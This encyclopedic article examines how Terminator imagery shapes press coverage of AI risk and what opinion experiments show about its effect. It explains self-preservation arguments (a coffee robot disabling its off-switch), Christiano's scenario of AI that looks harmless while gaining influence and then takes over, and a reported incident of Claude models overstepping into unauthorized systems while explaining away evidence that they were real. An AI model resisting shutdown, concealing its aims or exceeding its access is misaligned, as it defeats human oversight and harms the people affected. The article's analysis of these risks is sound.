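# Terminator imagery and Hollywood depictions as a burden on AI safety communication

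## How film robots came to illustrate news about AI risk

*The Terminator* (1984) is an American science-fiction film and the first of a long series. In it, Skynet, a computer network built by the US military, becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war against humanity and sends machines to kill the survivors. The most famous of these machines, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, is a red-eyed metal skeleton covered in human flesh. Journalists often illustrate or describe real artificial intelligence (AI) with stills, robots, names and catchphrases from the films. The term "Terminator imagery" covers all of this material.

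AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, here mainly loss of human control. The gravest such harm would be extinction, in which advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. The reasoning starts from misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims that differ from what its makers or users intended. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the most widely used textbook on AI, explained the idea to Danny Fortson of the *Sunday Times* in the autumn of 2019. He used the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and so lost his food and his family. In Russell's modern version, someone asks a machine to cure cancer. The machine reads the biomedical literature within hours, then gives every living person several tumours so that it can test its candidate drugs. It does this without malice, because it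 is the quickest route to a cure. Safety researchers also point to instrumental convergence, the argument that very different goals give an AI the same reasons to stay switched on and gain resources, so a harmless-sounding goal offers little protection.

None of this is easy to photograph, and Russell knew that newspapers tend to print pictures of the Terminator instead. He told Fortson that he refuses interviews "until you agree not to put a Terminator on it". Fortson found this a little ironic, because Russell had helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about killer drones. Fortson also admitted that his own newspaper had recently run a picture of a Terminator robot beside a review of Russell's book, *Human Compatible*.

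Researchers object to the picture for two conflicting reasons. People in AI safety mostly think it makes a real danger look silly. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a blog essay about a run of robot headlines in 2012, argues that the study of AI threats becomes a matter of "boffins pondering terminators". Readers then dismiss it on resemblance alone, which is the silliness heuristic of the title.

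Others think the picture makes an unreal or distant danger look real. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, said in late 2017 that the pictures with press articles on AI used to be "always Terminator, 100 percent", and he was glad to see fewer of them. According to the A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*, he also held that AI was "not even close to a rat" in general intelligence and posed no danger in the near or medium term. When a new Terminator film came out in 2019, several researchers made the same case in the BBC's *Why Terminator: Dark Fate is sending a shudder through AI labs*. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning, said that the best systems could not control the body of a mouse. Edward Grefenstette of Facebook said of an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, "that's not going to happen". Bengio wanted people to worry about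 surveillance, inequality and warfare, and Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, wanted them to worry about the damage AI was already doing to democracy.

In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute at Cambridge. The report says popular stories about AI focus on a small part of current research or on things "decades if not centuries away". According to the report, false fears of this sort could draw attention away from problems that already exist, such as bias in automated decisions and the loss of privacy, and could lead governments to regulate the wrong things.

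That timescale dates from 2018, and AI has advanced much faster than it allowed for. By late 2026 general-purpose models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The present harms remain, but it is now hard to dismiss the larger danger as a distraction on the grounds that it is far off. Bengio himself changed his mind, and in 2023 he signed a public statement that put extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

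Two researchers can ask an editor to drop the same film still, one hoping that readers will worry more about AI and the other hoping that they will worry less.

### The "Terminator centre"

A 2012 press release shows how pictures of film robots get attached to news about AI risk. On 25 November 2012, the University of Cambridge announced that the philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were proposing a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The release, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI as possible sources of "extinction-level" risk, and included neither the Terminator nor any other robot.

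Still, most of the University of Cambridge's text was about AI, and it gave journalists plenty of material. It opened with the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted an "ultra-intelligent machine" in 1965 and later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Price recalled Tallinn saying that in pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price himself drew a comparison with gorillas, which he said are dying out because people control the environment in ways that suit people, not because people are hostile to them. He conceded that the ideas could seem far-fetched, even "the stuff of science fiction", but argued that this was an additional danger if it kept real risks from being seriously investigated.

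The Associated Press article *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012) stayed close to Price's meaning. It named HAL, the computer in Kubrick's film, as a fictional example, then quoted Price at length. He feared "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us".

The same quotation appears near the end of the BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, which opens very differently. The BBC led with a still of the Terminator robot, with a caption about the machines starting to turn on humans in the film, and briefly described Skynet. It also reported that the scientists thought it "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about a robot uprising. Price had called it dangerous to dismiss the concerns, but none of his quoted remarks mention an uprising.

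The framing spread from there. Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out, which can change how people judge it. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre* (2012) cited the BBC and added the words "Terminator style". The Daily Mail announced a "Terminator centre". Fox News' *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University*, credited to the Sun, included two film stills and opened with a sentence about "Terminator studies". In India, the Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012) used agency copy that credited the Daily Mail.

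Most of the distortion in these stories was in the headlines and pictures, which suggested a war with robots. Further down, Fox News listed climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology beside AI, and quoted Price on intelligences "simply indifferent to us", which is close to a plain statement of misalignment. Only readers who got that far saw the researchers' argument.

Some outlets did not rely on the films. The Independent illustrated *Will machines kill mankind?* (Legge, 2012) with a violin-playing Toyota robot, and New Scientist's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012) covered nuclear war, engineered plagues and climate change as well as escaped robots. They seem to have been in the minority. On LessWrong, a web forum with many readers interested in AI safety, the user betterthanwell linked to 16 of the stories in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk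 (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012). Another user, Manfred, found a Terminator picture in 8 of them and a reference to the films in the text of 11. Only New Scientist's had neither a Terminator picture nor a mention of HAL or Arnold Schwarzenegger. The 16 stories were a small, hand-picked sample, as Google News listed 119 sources at the time.

The researchers were partly responsible for the coverage. In the same thread Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that the Cambridge group had run a deliberate and well-organised "media splash", and that he was pleased to see the term existential risk reach the public at all. The centre also survived the headlines. *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's statement of the centre's influence for a national research assessment, credits it with setting up a parliamentary group on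 future generations and co-writing a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI that the House of Lords cited. The university had good reason to be generous, and the statement doesn't show whether more sober headlines would have made the centre's work easier.

### Why editors choose the robot

Software gives picture editors little to photograph, so they turned to film robots to illustrate news about AI risk. The Royal Society published the fullest account of this, based on four workshops held between May 2017 and May 2018 with more than 150 experts, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and policymakers. The workshops examined AI narratives, the fictional and nonfictional stories through which people talk about intelligent machines, and focused mainly on Britain and the English-speaking West.

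Part of their explanation is that news outlets that have lost income to digital competitors need attention to sell advertising, and familiar, sensational pictures attract it. Staff under time pressure also rely on a ready-made stock of images and metaphors. The Royal Society concluded that British press stories on AI safety usually use the Terminator.

Editors could only borrow images from films that were already famous. Studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. The Royal Society quotes Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, as saying that "the system abhors originality", and says this is why the Terminator franchise, which began in 1984, had a sixth film due in 2019. Machine intelligence takes human form in film and television because the easiest way to dramatize it is to have an actor play it. Drama also needs conflict, and a story about a perfect world is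 dull. Fiction does have intelligent machines without bodies, such as the system that runs everything in E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* and the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, but these come from books, so editors have no film stills to reprint.

A comparison with Japan suggests that little of this has to do with the technology. According to the Royal Society, the figure that most often represents intelligent machines there is Doraemon, a friendly, podgy blue robot cat.

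The Oxford Uehiro Centre's essay adds an explanation that fits the events of 2012 well. The contrast between staid old Cambridge and the wild future threats studied there makes a good story, whether or not anyone takes it seriously. Outlets then copy one another, losing some accuracy each time. Journalists form their impression of the subject from the resulting pictures and use them again in later stories. Editors know that these pictures attract readers. The BBC's 2019 article reports that Bryson skips past Terminator stills as if they were adverts and that Neil Lawrence of Cambridge considers them clickbait. It ends with the question of whether readers would have clicked without the killer robot at the top.

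This is informed opinion, and the Royal Society presented it as such. The workshops produced a synthesis of discussions, without a systematic review or a count of pictures. Its suggestions for future research included a study of the previous ten years of coverage to establish how common the recurring images are.

### How common the pictures and the gloom are

*More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) examined images in six German national quality newspapers and magazines from all of 2019 and from the year beginning in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The study included every illustrated article with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in its headline or subtitle, a total of 589 articles and 818 images, and recorded each object in the images.

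| Share of objects in the images | 2019 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Human figures | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Computers | 9% | 13% |

The people shown were mostly the protagonists of the articles, often scientists and managers. Because one image can hold several objects, these figures understate the share of images with a robot, but not by enough to change the result. The 67 robots from the later period appeared in at most one image in ten, and those from 2019 in at most a little under a quarter. Only 8 per cent of the later articles on generative AI showed a robot. Nearly all the robots had a human shape (97 per cent in 2022/23). Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT changed journalists' idea of AI from a humanlike machine to an ordinary computer program. Screenshots of ChatGPT were among the most common computer images after its release.

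Earlier findings are less clear. The German team cite an automated analysis by Zhai and colleagues in which robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019, but they doubt the quality of its data. They also cite Kong's study of images in the New York Times and China Daily. People appeared in 72 and 85 per cent of those images respectively, but images of AI itself typically showed a humanoid robot.

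The tone of the articles, like their pictures, gives the complaint little support. In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) used a Google tool to score the emotional tone of news coverage from 1956 to 2018. They did not find the negative slant that many AI scientists assume. They use the term "Terminator Syndrome" for the scientists' belief that hostile coverage, including Terminator imagery, is to blame for public worry about AI. They think this belief may discourage scientists from talking to journalists and the public.

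Rasmus Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, reached a similar conclusion from wider reading. Computer scientists had told him privately that coverage was relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, he acknowledges that such articles exist, including some illustrated with Terminator stills, but finds most coverage positive and led by industry. In British news in 2018, nearly 60 per cent of articles on AI were prompted by a company's product, initiative or announcement, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A review of 30 studies by Brause and colleagues likewise found "largely positive evaluations" of AI. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!* (Samuel, Khanna and colleagues, 2025), which applies language-analysis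 software to the news, instead describes a "news-driven spread" of fear about AI. Nielsen also notes that early work on British headlines about generative AI found that they alternated between promise and warnings of imminent danger.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that the press covers AI in general as a horror film. They are much less relevant to the complaint from AI safety, which is about the small share of stories that deal with loss of control or extinction. If one AI article in twenty were of this kind and half of those carried a Terminator still, the still would appear in 2.5 per cent of all AI articles. It would barely show up in a sample of all AI coverage, but anyone who followed the risk debate would see it constantly. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues classified robot images by the type of AI under discussion, so their figures give no rate for articles about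 extinction. They also left out tabloids, where they had found few illustrated articles on AI, and they warn against applying the results to other media or countries. Sentiment scores measure only an article's words, so an article with a positive score can still carry a Terminator picture.

Manfred's tally of 8 in 16 is for risk stories alone, but it covers one announcement in one week of 2012. Horváthová (2025), in a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, examines British news about AI as an existential risk and how it draws on science fiction. She uses discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts present their subject, which is not designed to estimate how often a picture appears.

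## What the films get right and wrong about the danger

How much an image from the Terminator films misleads readers depends on how closely the films match what safety researchers fear. The dispute is mostly about *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), and people on both sides have often argued without remembering the plot clearly.

### Motive

Safety researchers usually object that the machines in the films hate people, whereas a real AI would be indifferent to them. In the transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute [MIRI], 2018), the author and podcaster Sam Harris dismisses as a "cartoon fear" the idea that AI will become "spontaneously malicious". Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, one of the first groups to work on AI safety, replies that people on all sides are tired of seeing the Terminator beside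 every article on the subject, and that nobody sensible expects computer chips to start wanting to hurt people for no reason. The journalist Kelsey Piper similarly complained in March 2021 on *The Weeds*, a policy podcast, about stories in which "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity". Huw Price had made the same distinction in the BBC report of 2012.

*AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not*, a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post by a writer using the name skluug, points out that Skynet doesn't hate anyone. The post also defends the comparison as honest and good strategy. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the second, a reprogrammed Terminator explains that Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and "Skynet fights back". Neither speech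 mentions hatred. skluug suspects that people who think otherwise have *The Matrix* in mind, in which a machine calls humanity a plague. HAL also has a practical motive in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, because the crew have discussed shutting it down, which HAL thinks would endanger the mission.

The first two Terminator films give slightly different reasons for Skynet's attack, as the journalist Matthew Yglesias notes in *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022). As he reads the first film, a system ordered to eliminate threats concludes that everyone is a threat. That would be misalignment, and TNW's *A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse* (2019) similarly says the robots kill "because we accidentally told them to". In the second film, people are a threat to Skynet, which cannot achieve its goals if they switch it off.

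This reading explains the scene without hatred, but it assumes Skynet had a goal, because the safety argument treats survival as a means to something else. Neither speech explains what Skynet was trying to achieve when its operators tried to shut it down. Without a goal, the scene fits equally well with a machine that has an animal's instinct to stay alive.

The films also leave out much of what researchers mean by indifference. Skynet hunts people because they are in its way, while the gorillas in Price's example are dying out although nobody is trying to wipe them out. The difference hardly affects the case for worrying about AI, since the victims die either way. But it could affect what people look out for, because someone who expects hostility may overlook a machine that is carrying out its instructions.

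### Survival as an instinct or as a means

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun wrote for Scientific American, argues that AI would not have a survival instinct. Intelligence, they say, is the ability to pursue a goal and does not supply the goal. Animals want to survive because natural selection built that into them. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others, so people expect intelligent beings to seek dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they "did not need to evolve a survival instinct" and will serve whatever goals people give them. As evidence that intelligence does not always bring a drive to dominate, Zador and LeCun cite orangutans, which are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and whose females do not seek dominance. They conclude that the Terminator scenario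 distracts people from AI weapons and lost jobs.

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, where Russell replied. A web forum preserved the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell's example uses a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses the actions that earn it the most reward on average. The figures here are only for illustration:

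- A robot earns 1 point for delivering a cup of coffee and nothing for anything else.
- A person nearby has a 1 per cent chance of switching it off on the way, so it can expect 0.99 points.
- The robot also has a button that disables the person at no cost. Pressing it raises the expected score to 1.

The best plan therefore includes pressing the button whenever the chance of being switched off is above zero. Russell stressed that the robot has "no built-in survival instinct, nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully". Almost any other errand gives the same result, because a machine that is off cannot finish it, and this pattern is called instrumental convergence. Another participant, Elliot Olds, gave the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market, which would resist shutdown and seek power for the same reason.

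The essay does not answer this argument, because it rules out only a drive that Russell's robot never had. The films make that mistake easy. Zador and LeCun take HAL and Skynet to represent the fear, show that nothing would give a machine such a drive, and treat the fear as answered. Three years earlier, Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that critics of such warnings "often attack the plot of films". Eden, who defended the warnings, also misremembered the plot, describing Skynet as malevolent.

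Both critics did address the stronger claim in the Facebook comments. Zador replied that disabling people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 2 per cent risk of failure, the robot's expected score would be only 0.98 points, and it would do better to leave the person alone. The threat of retaliation protects people only while they are strong enough to carry it out. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

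LeCun's main reply was that anyone clever enough to build such a machine would include safeguards, just as a carmaker includes brakes. A 10-point penalty for harming anyone would indeed make the button a terrible choice. LeCun also noted that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a finished job, but Skynet had the ongoing job of defending a country.

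Russell countered that companies give machines the wrong objectives all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped choosing content to maximize clicks, as an example of people fixing a mistake. Russell took it as proof that a capable company could give the wrong objective to a system that reaches billions of people. By the end LeCun agreed that nobody can foresee every effect of a set of incentives, and said people must therefore be able to update a machine's objectives. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a dangerously powerful machine whose objectives people could not change. But Russell's argument about the off switch also applies to new instructions. Either can stop the robot from fetching the coffee, so the robot gains by preventing both.

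Bengio thought that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not because human survival was at stake. So the critics have an answer to the stronger claim, but it depends on engineers getting the safeguards right and has little to do with the fact that AI did not evolve.

Later work gives the critics some support. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), staying switched on may help an agent with one goal without helping with everything it cares about. Instrumental convergence therefore can't show that advanced AI would be catastrophically hard to shut down without substantial further assumptions. Experiments have not settled the matter. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 report by Schlatter and colleagues of AI agents resisting shutdown, and a reply by Rajamanoharan and Nanda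 that the agents may simply have had conflicting instructions.

In 2019 LeCun could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. AI agents now work alone for many hours, and some have done harm while doing so. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had been reckless, taking harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task", and that they had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. The incidents are much closer to the coffee robot than to Skynet's rebellion, but they are not evidence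 of self-preservation, because nobody was trying to switch the models off. They count against LeCun's confidence in safeguards, because Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. But a re-creation of one test suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour, since the worst model was willing to do severe harm about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

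### Consciousness and bodies

In *Terminator 2*, war follows as soon as Skynet becomes self-aware. Zador and LeCun also assume sentience when they ask why "a sentient AI" would want to take over the world. The safety argument does not need sentience. Russell's robot has only a score to maximize, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that uses up all the material on Earth to make paperclips. The essay *Domination* explains that such a machine needs no "evil sentience" to cause a catastrophe.

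The film's plot doesn't require Skynet to become self-aware. Its operators could still have panicked and tried to shut it down if it had simply been far more capable than they expected. But this detail is misleading, because a reader who thinks the danger begins when a machine becomes self-aware can ignore every warning about machines without self-awareness.

Whether the machine has a body matters even less to the danger. An android gets most of the screen time, and, as the Royal Society noted, an actor is the easiest way to put a machine on film. But Skynet kills most of its victims with nuclear missiles before it sends any android back in time, and it has no body of its own in the first two films. Yglesias calls the question of whether AI can control a body a "red herring", since a computer can obviously fire a missile. Bengio's 2019 remark that the best systems could not control the body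 of a mouse applies to the android but not to Skynet. On this point, press pictures are further from the researchers' argument than the films are, because editors print the robot and leave out the computer network that started the war.

### Speed

Skynet goes online on 4 August, learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware 25 days later. In the first film it decides to exterminate humanity in a microsecond. Researchers call such a rapid rise a fast takeoff, and skluug considers the films fairly faithful to Yudkowsky and Bostrom's version, in which a single system quickly becomes able to endanger everyone.

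Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, expected AI to go wrong more slowly than it does in the films. *What failure looks like*, which he posted in March 2019, rejects the "stereotyped image" of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise and describes two other ways AI could go wrong.

Christiano calls the first "going out with a whimper". Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure, but these are often only stand-ins for what people want. Police can use it to reduce the number of reported crimes, for instance, which is not the same as preventing crime. At first people notice the gap and correct it. As the systems grow more complex, human reasoning can no longer keep up, and police forces end up creating a false sense of security while companies manipulate their customers. People do get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment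 when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

"Going out with a bang" argues that training may not weed out AI systems that seek influence for their own purposes, because training keeps whatever performs well and these systems will perform well to gain influence. In its scenario, they make themselves useful and look harmless until society depends on them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a chain of failures from which people cannot recover. In another version, which needs no open catastrophe, military leaders give an order one day and find that it is ignored.

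Dylan Matthews of Vox described both scenarios in an article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." He took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people, which made the second scenario sound like a world of manipulative advisers. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected that the scenario could well involve robot armies seizing control. Christiano agreed that Vox had made a mistake. In a reply that skluug quotes, he said that "controls the military" was a central example of what he meant by influence and that the second part "really is more like Terminator". skluug adds that the article also got the film wrong by saying that people built Skynet in order to slaughter people.

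The headline therefore suits the first scenario much better than the second. The difference in speed affects what governments can do, since a slow failure gives them years to act but perhaps no clear signal that they should. It matters less to the basic argument. Christiano thought the underlying problems were the same at either speed, and that if progress were fast enough his expectations would "start to look more like the caricature".

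### Whether people could fight back

The survivors in the films form an army and eventually beat Skynet. skluug points out that the war is a roughly fair fight in which the machines do nothing especially clever, because there would be no film if people had no chance. Skynet does make one cunning move, when it fires its missiles at Russia knowing that the counterattack will destroy its enemies in America.

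Many safety researchers expect a far more one-sided contest. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). If they are right, the danger is, in skluug's phrase, "worse than Terminator". A Lawfare review of their book treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. LeCun was sure in 2019 that it would not. He argued that a large machine is vulnerable to physical attack, much as a virus can kill an infinitely more intelligent person, and that a second machine built only to stop the first "will win every time" if it has similar computing power. Bengio understood Russell's worry to be that these defensive machines would carry weapons and could be misaligned themselves.

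Christiano's scenarios give another reason why the image of a war is misleading. He expected people to lose control before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, because an AI would have easier ways to take power than winning a straightforward war. By the time there was an enemy to shoot at, it would be too late to prevent the disaster.

The films are more realistic about how hard it is to stop people from building such a machine. In *Terminator 2* the heroes blow up the laboratory developing Skynet, and in the third film they learn they have only delayed it. Yglesias thinks this is right, because the American military competes with those of Russia and China, and none of them would give up the research after losing one laboratory.

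## Whether the imagery changes what people think

A film can portray a danger roughly accurately and still make people less willing to hear about it. Anders Sandberg, who wrote the Oxford Uehiro Centre's essay on the Cambridge headlines of 2012, thought that the silliness heuristic, the snap dismissal of claims that look ridiculous, works by association, much as disgust does. A picture of the Terminator reminds readers of a film full of time travel and one-liners. They associate the film's silliness with the researcher's claim and dismiss the claim without considering the argument for it.

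### From a silly film to a silly claim

Sandberg's essay for the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes several ways a claim can look silly. It can offend common sense or seem to have no practical use. It can also be socially embarrassing, because people associate it with low-status groups and fear looking foolish, or politically awkward, because it has few supporters. Sandberg wrote, without giving evidence, that education and status offer no protection, and that important people are often more susceptible than others to the social and political kinds of silliness. If he was right, Terminator imagery could do the most harm among officials, funders and senior scientists, whose support AI safety researchers especially need.

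An English professor who studies superheroes gave a good example of social silliness in *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, an open letter to the new Cambridge centre. "It's rare to find folks willing to look sillier than me," the professor wrote, before listing the founders' degrees and books and marvelling that such people took a "robot holocaust" seriously. The professor knew the objection to this joke, because the letter quotes the researchers' request that people stop treating intelligent machines as science fiction.

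The inference is a bad one. Screenwriters gave Skynet missiles because they made a good story, so the plot is almost no evidence of whether engineers can control a real system. People's sense of what is absurd comes from past experience, which is little help with a technology nobody has lived with. Sandberg argued that if astronomers disagreed about whether a large asteroid might hit the Earth, most people would happily pay for better measurements, even if a collision was unlikely, but hardly anyone would pay for a study of the risk from demon summoning. He thought many people put AI in the same category as demons without checking what experts believed. AI experts in fact disagreed, like the astronomers in his example.

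*Big bang, low bar* (2023) argues that the greater the potential damage, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously, a principle its title is meant to sum up. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so even a reader who thinks extinction very unlikely has good reason to want someone to study it. A reply beneath Sandberg's essay proposed a lower limit of one in seven billion per year, because with about seven billion people alive at the time, any smaller risk meant less than one expected death a year. The resemblance to a film might reasonably lower someone's estimate a little, but it could hardly reduce a one-in-a-thousand risk to that level.

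*Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument* offers a partial defence of the silliness heuristic, based on which ideas people hear about. Suppose that one idea in ten is sound, whether or not it appears in a film. Suppose also that people hear about every idea that appears in a film, but otherwise only about the sound ones. Then all the ideas they hear from other sources are sound, but only a tenth of the ideas from films are. Learning that an idea appeared in a film would then count against it, even though appearing there did not make it less likely to be sound. The real proportions are surely less extreme, but the reasoning holds for someone who knows nothing else about the idea. Most of this reason for doubt disappears once that person has examined the argument for the idea, which people who rely on the heuristic never do.

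### Film villains beside a warning

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) came closest to testing Terminator imagery directly. The experiment was part of a nationally representative online survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Each person read a short definition of AI and was then randomly assigned one of four texts and one of four sets of pictures, for 16 combinations in all.

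The hopeful text told people that AI could make them safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. The warning was that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Some people read both texts and some read neither. The pictures were as follows:

- an Amazon Echo Dot, the speaker that runs Alexa, and the logo of Apple's Siri
- two real personal robots
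- the Skynet logo, a Terminator robot and Ultron, the villain of an Avengers film
- no picture at all

Participants then rated their support for developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI. Bingaman and colleagues reversed the scores for the ban and averaged the three answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

The pictures by themselves made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.25). If pictures had no effect at all, chance would still produce differences this large in about a quarter of such experiments. The texts had a small effect:

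| Text | Average support for AI (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Hopeful | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Warning | 2.41 |

Only the difference between the hopeful text and the warning was statistically significant, and it was small. If one reader of each text were picked at random, the reader of the hopeful text would be the more supportive about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the choice of text had no effect.

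The pictures had a small effect in combination with the texts. Average support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful text. The interaction between text and picture explained about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers (partial eta squared of 0.01), after setting aside the separate effects of each. Nearly all the rest came from differences between individuals.

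The gap of 0.48 points, which sounds more impressive than 1 per cent, is between the two most extreme of 16 groups. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically put about 0.3 points between the highest and the lowest. The two groups also differed in both text and pictures, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the film villains. People who had just seen Skynet and read about the end of humanity still averaged slightly above 2, the neutral point.

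People who saw the Terminator picture with the warning supported AI less than people who read the warning without a picture. The silliness heuristic predicts the opposite, because a picture that made the warning look ridiculous should have led people to dismiss it and support AI more. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that a picture with the same message as the text helps readers interpret both. The difference between the two groups may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the picture made the warning look ridiculous.

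This was a very light test, however. People saw a few pictures and a sentence or two, once, without a news story, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Ultron appeared alongside the Terminator, so the experiment can't separate their effects. With roughly 500 people for each set of pictures, it could easily have missed an average effect of 0.1 points. An average can also hide opposite reactions. If the villains frightened half the viewers and amused the rest, support for AI could fall in the first group and rise in the second, leaving the average unchanged.

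### Longer warnings and humanlike wording

Longer texts change opinions more. In May 2024, Americans who read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI were more pessimistic about its future effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life than those who read only a definition, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing software as if it were a person distorts what readers think of it, a worry related to the one about film robots. Between January and May 2026, they asked Americans to read even longer texts, seven or eight pages of news articles and similar material, and to answer questions before and after. Of the 815 people in the final sample, 718 read about either language models or recommendation systems. Half the versions used humanlike wording,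 such as "how they think", and half used plainer phrases, such as "the mechanisms behind them".

The wording made little or no difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on every measure except one, where it was inconclusive. A picture of an android makes software look human far more vividly than a verb does, so the result doesn't carry over directly to images.

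The other 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet, with extracts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. One passage compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These are measures of how strong the evidence is that opinions changed, not of how much they changed.

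The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their minds about the risk of losing control of AI, the central worry in AI safety. The study had no control group and compared readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. It also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, so part of the shift in those answers may come from the questions. Even so, a few pages of warnings can change some opinions within an hour. Nobody has tested whether the same pages would work less well under a picture of the Terminator.

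### Killer robots and science-fiction fans

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Defenders of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using popular culture to frighten the public. In 2018 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, published an experiment testing whether popular culture has this effect. They summarized it for Good Authority, a political science website.

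Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of hit films and television series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered them afterwards. The researchers also tested the effect of calling the weapons "killer robots".

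Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that support for a ban campaign did not depend on whether the question used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". She concluded that people were afraid of the weapons themselves and that campaigners were channelling this fear rather than creating it. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons.

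Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Asking about films first strengthened that opposition, but only among the most devoted viewers. The link between viewing and opposition does not prove that films caused it, since people who choose to watch a lot of science fiction may differ in other ways. The effect of question order is better evidence, because Young and Carpenter controlled the order, but it comes from a small part of the sample.

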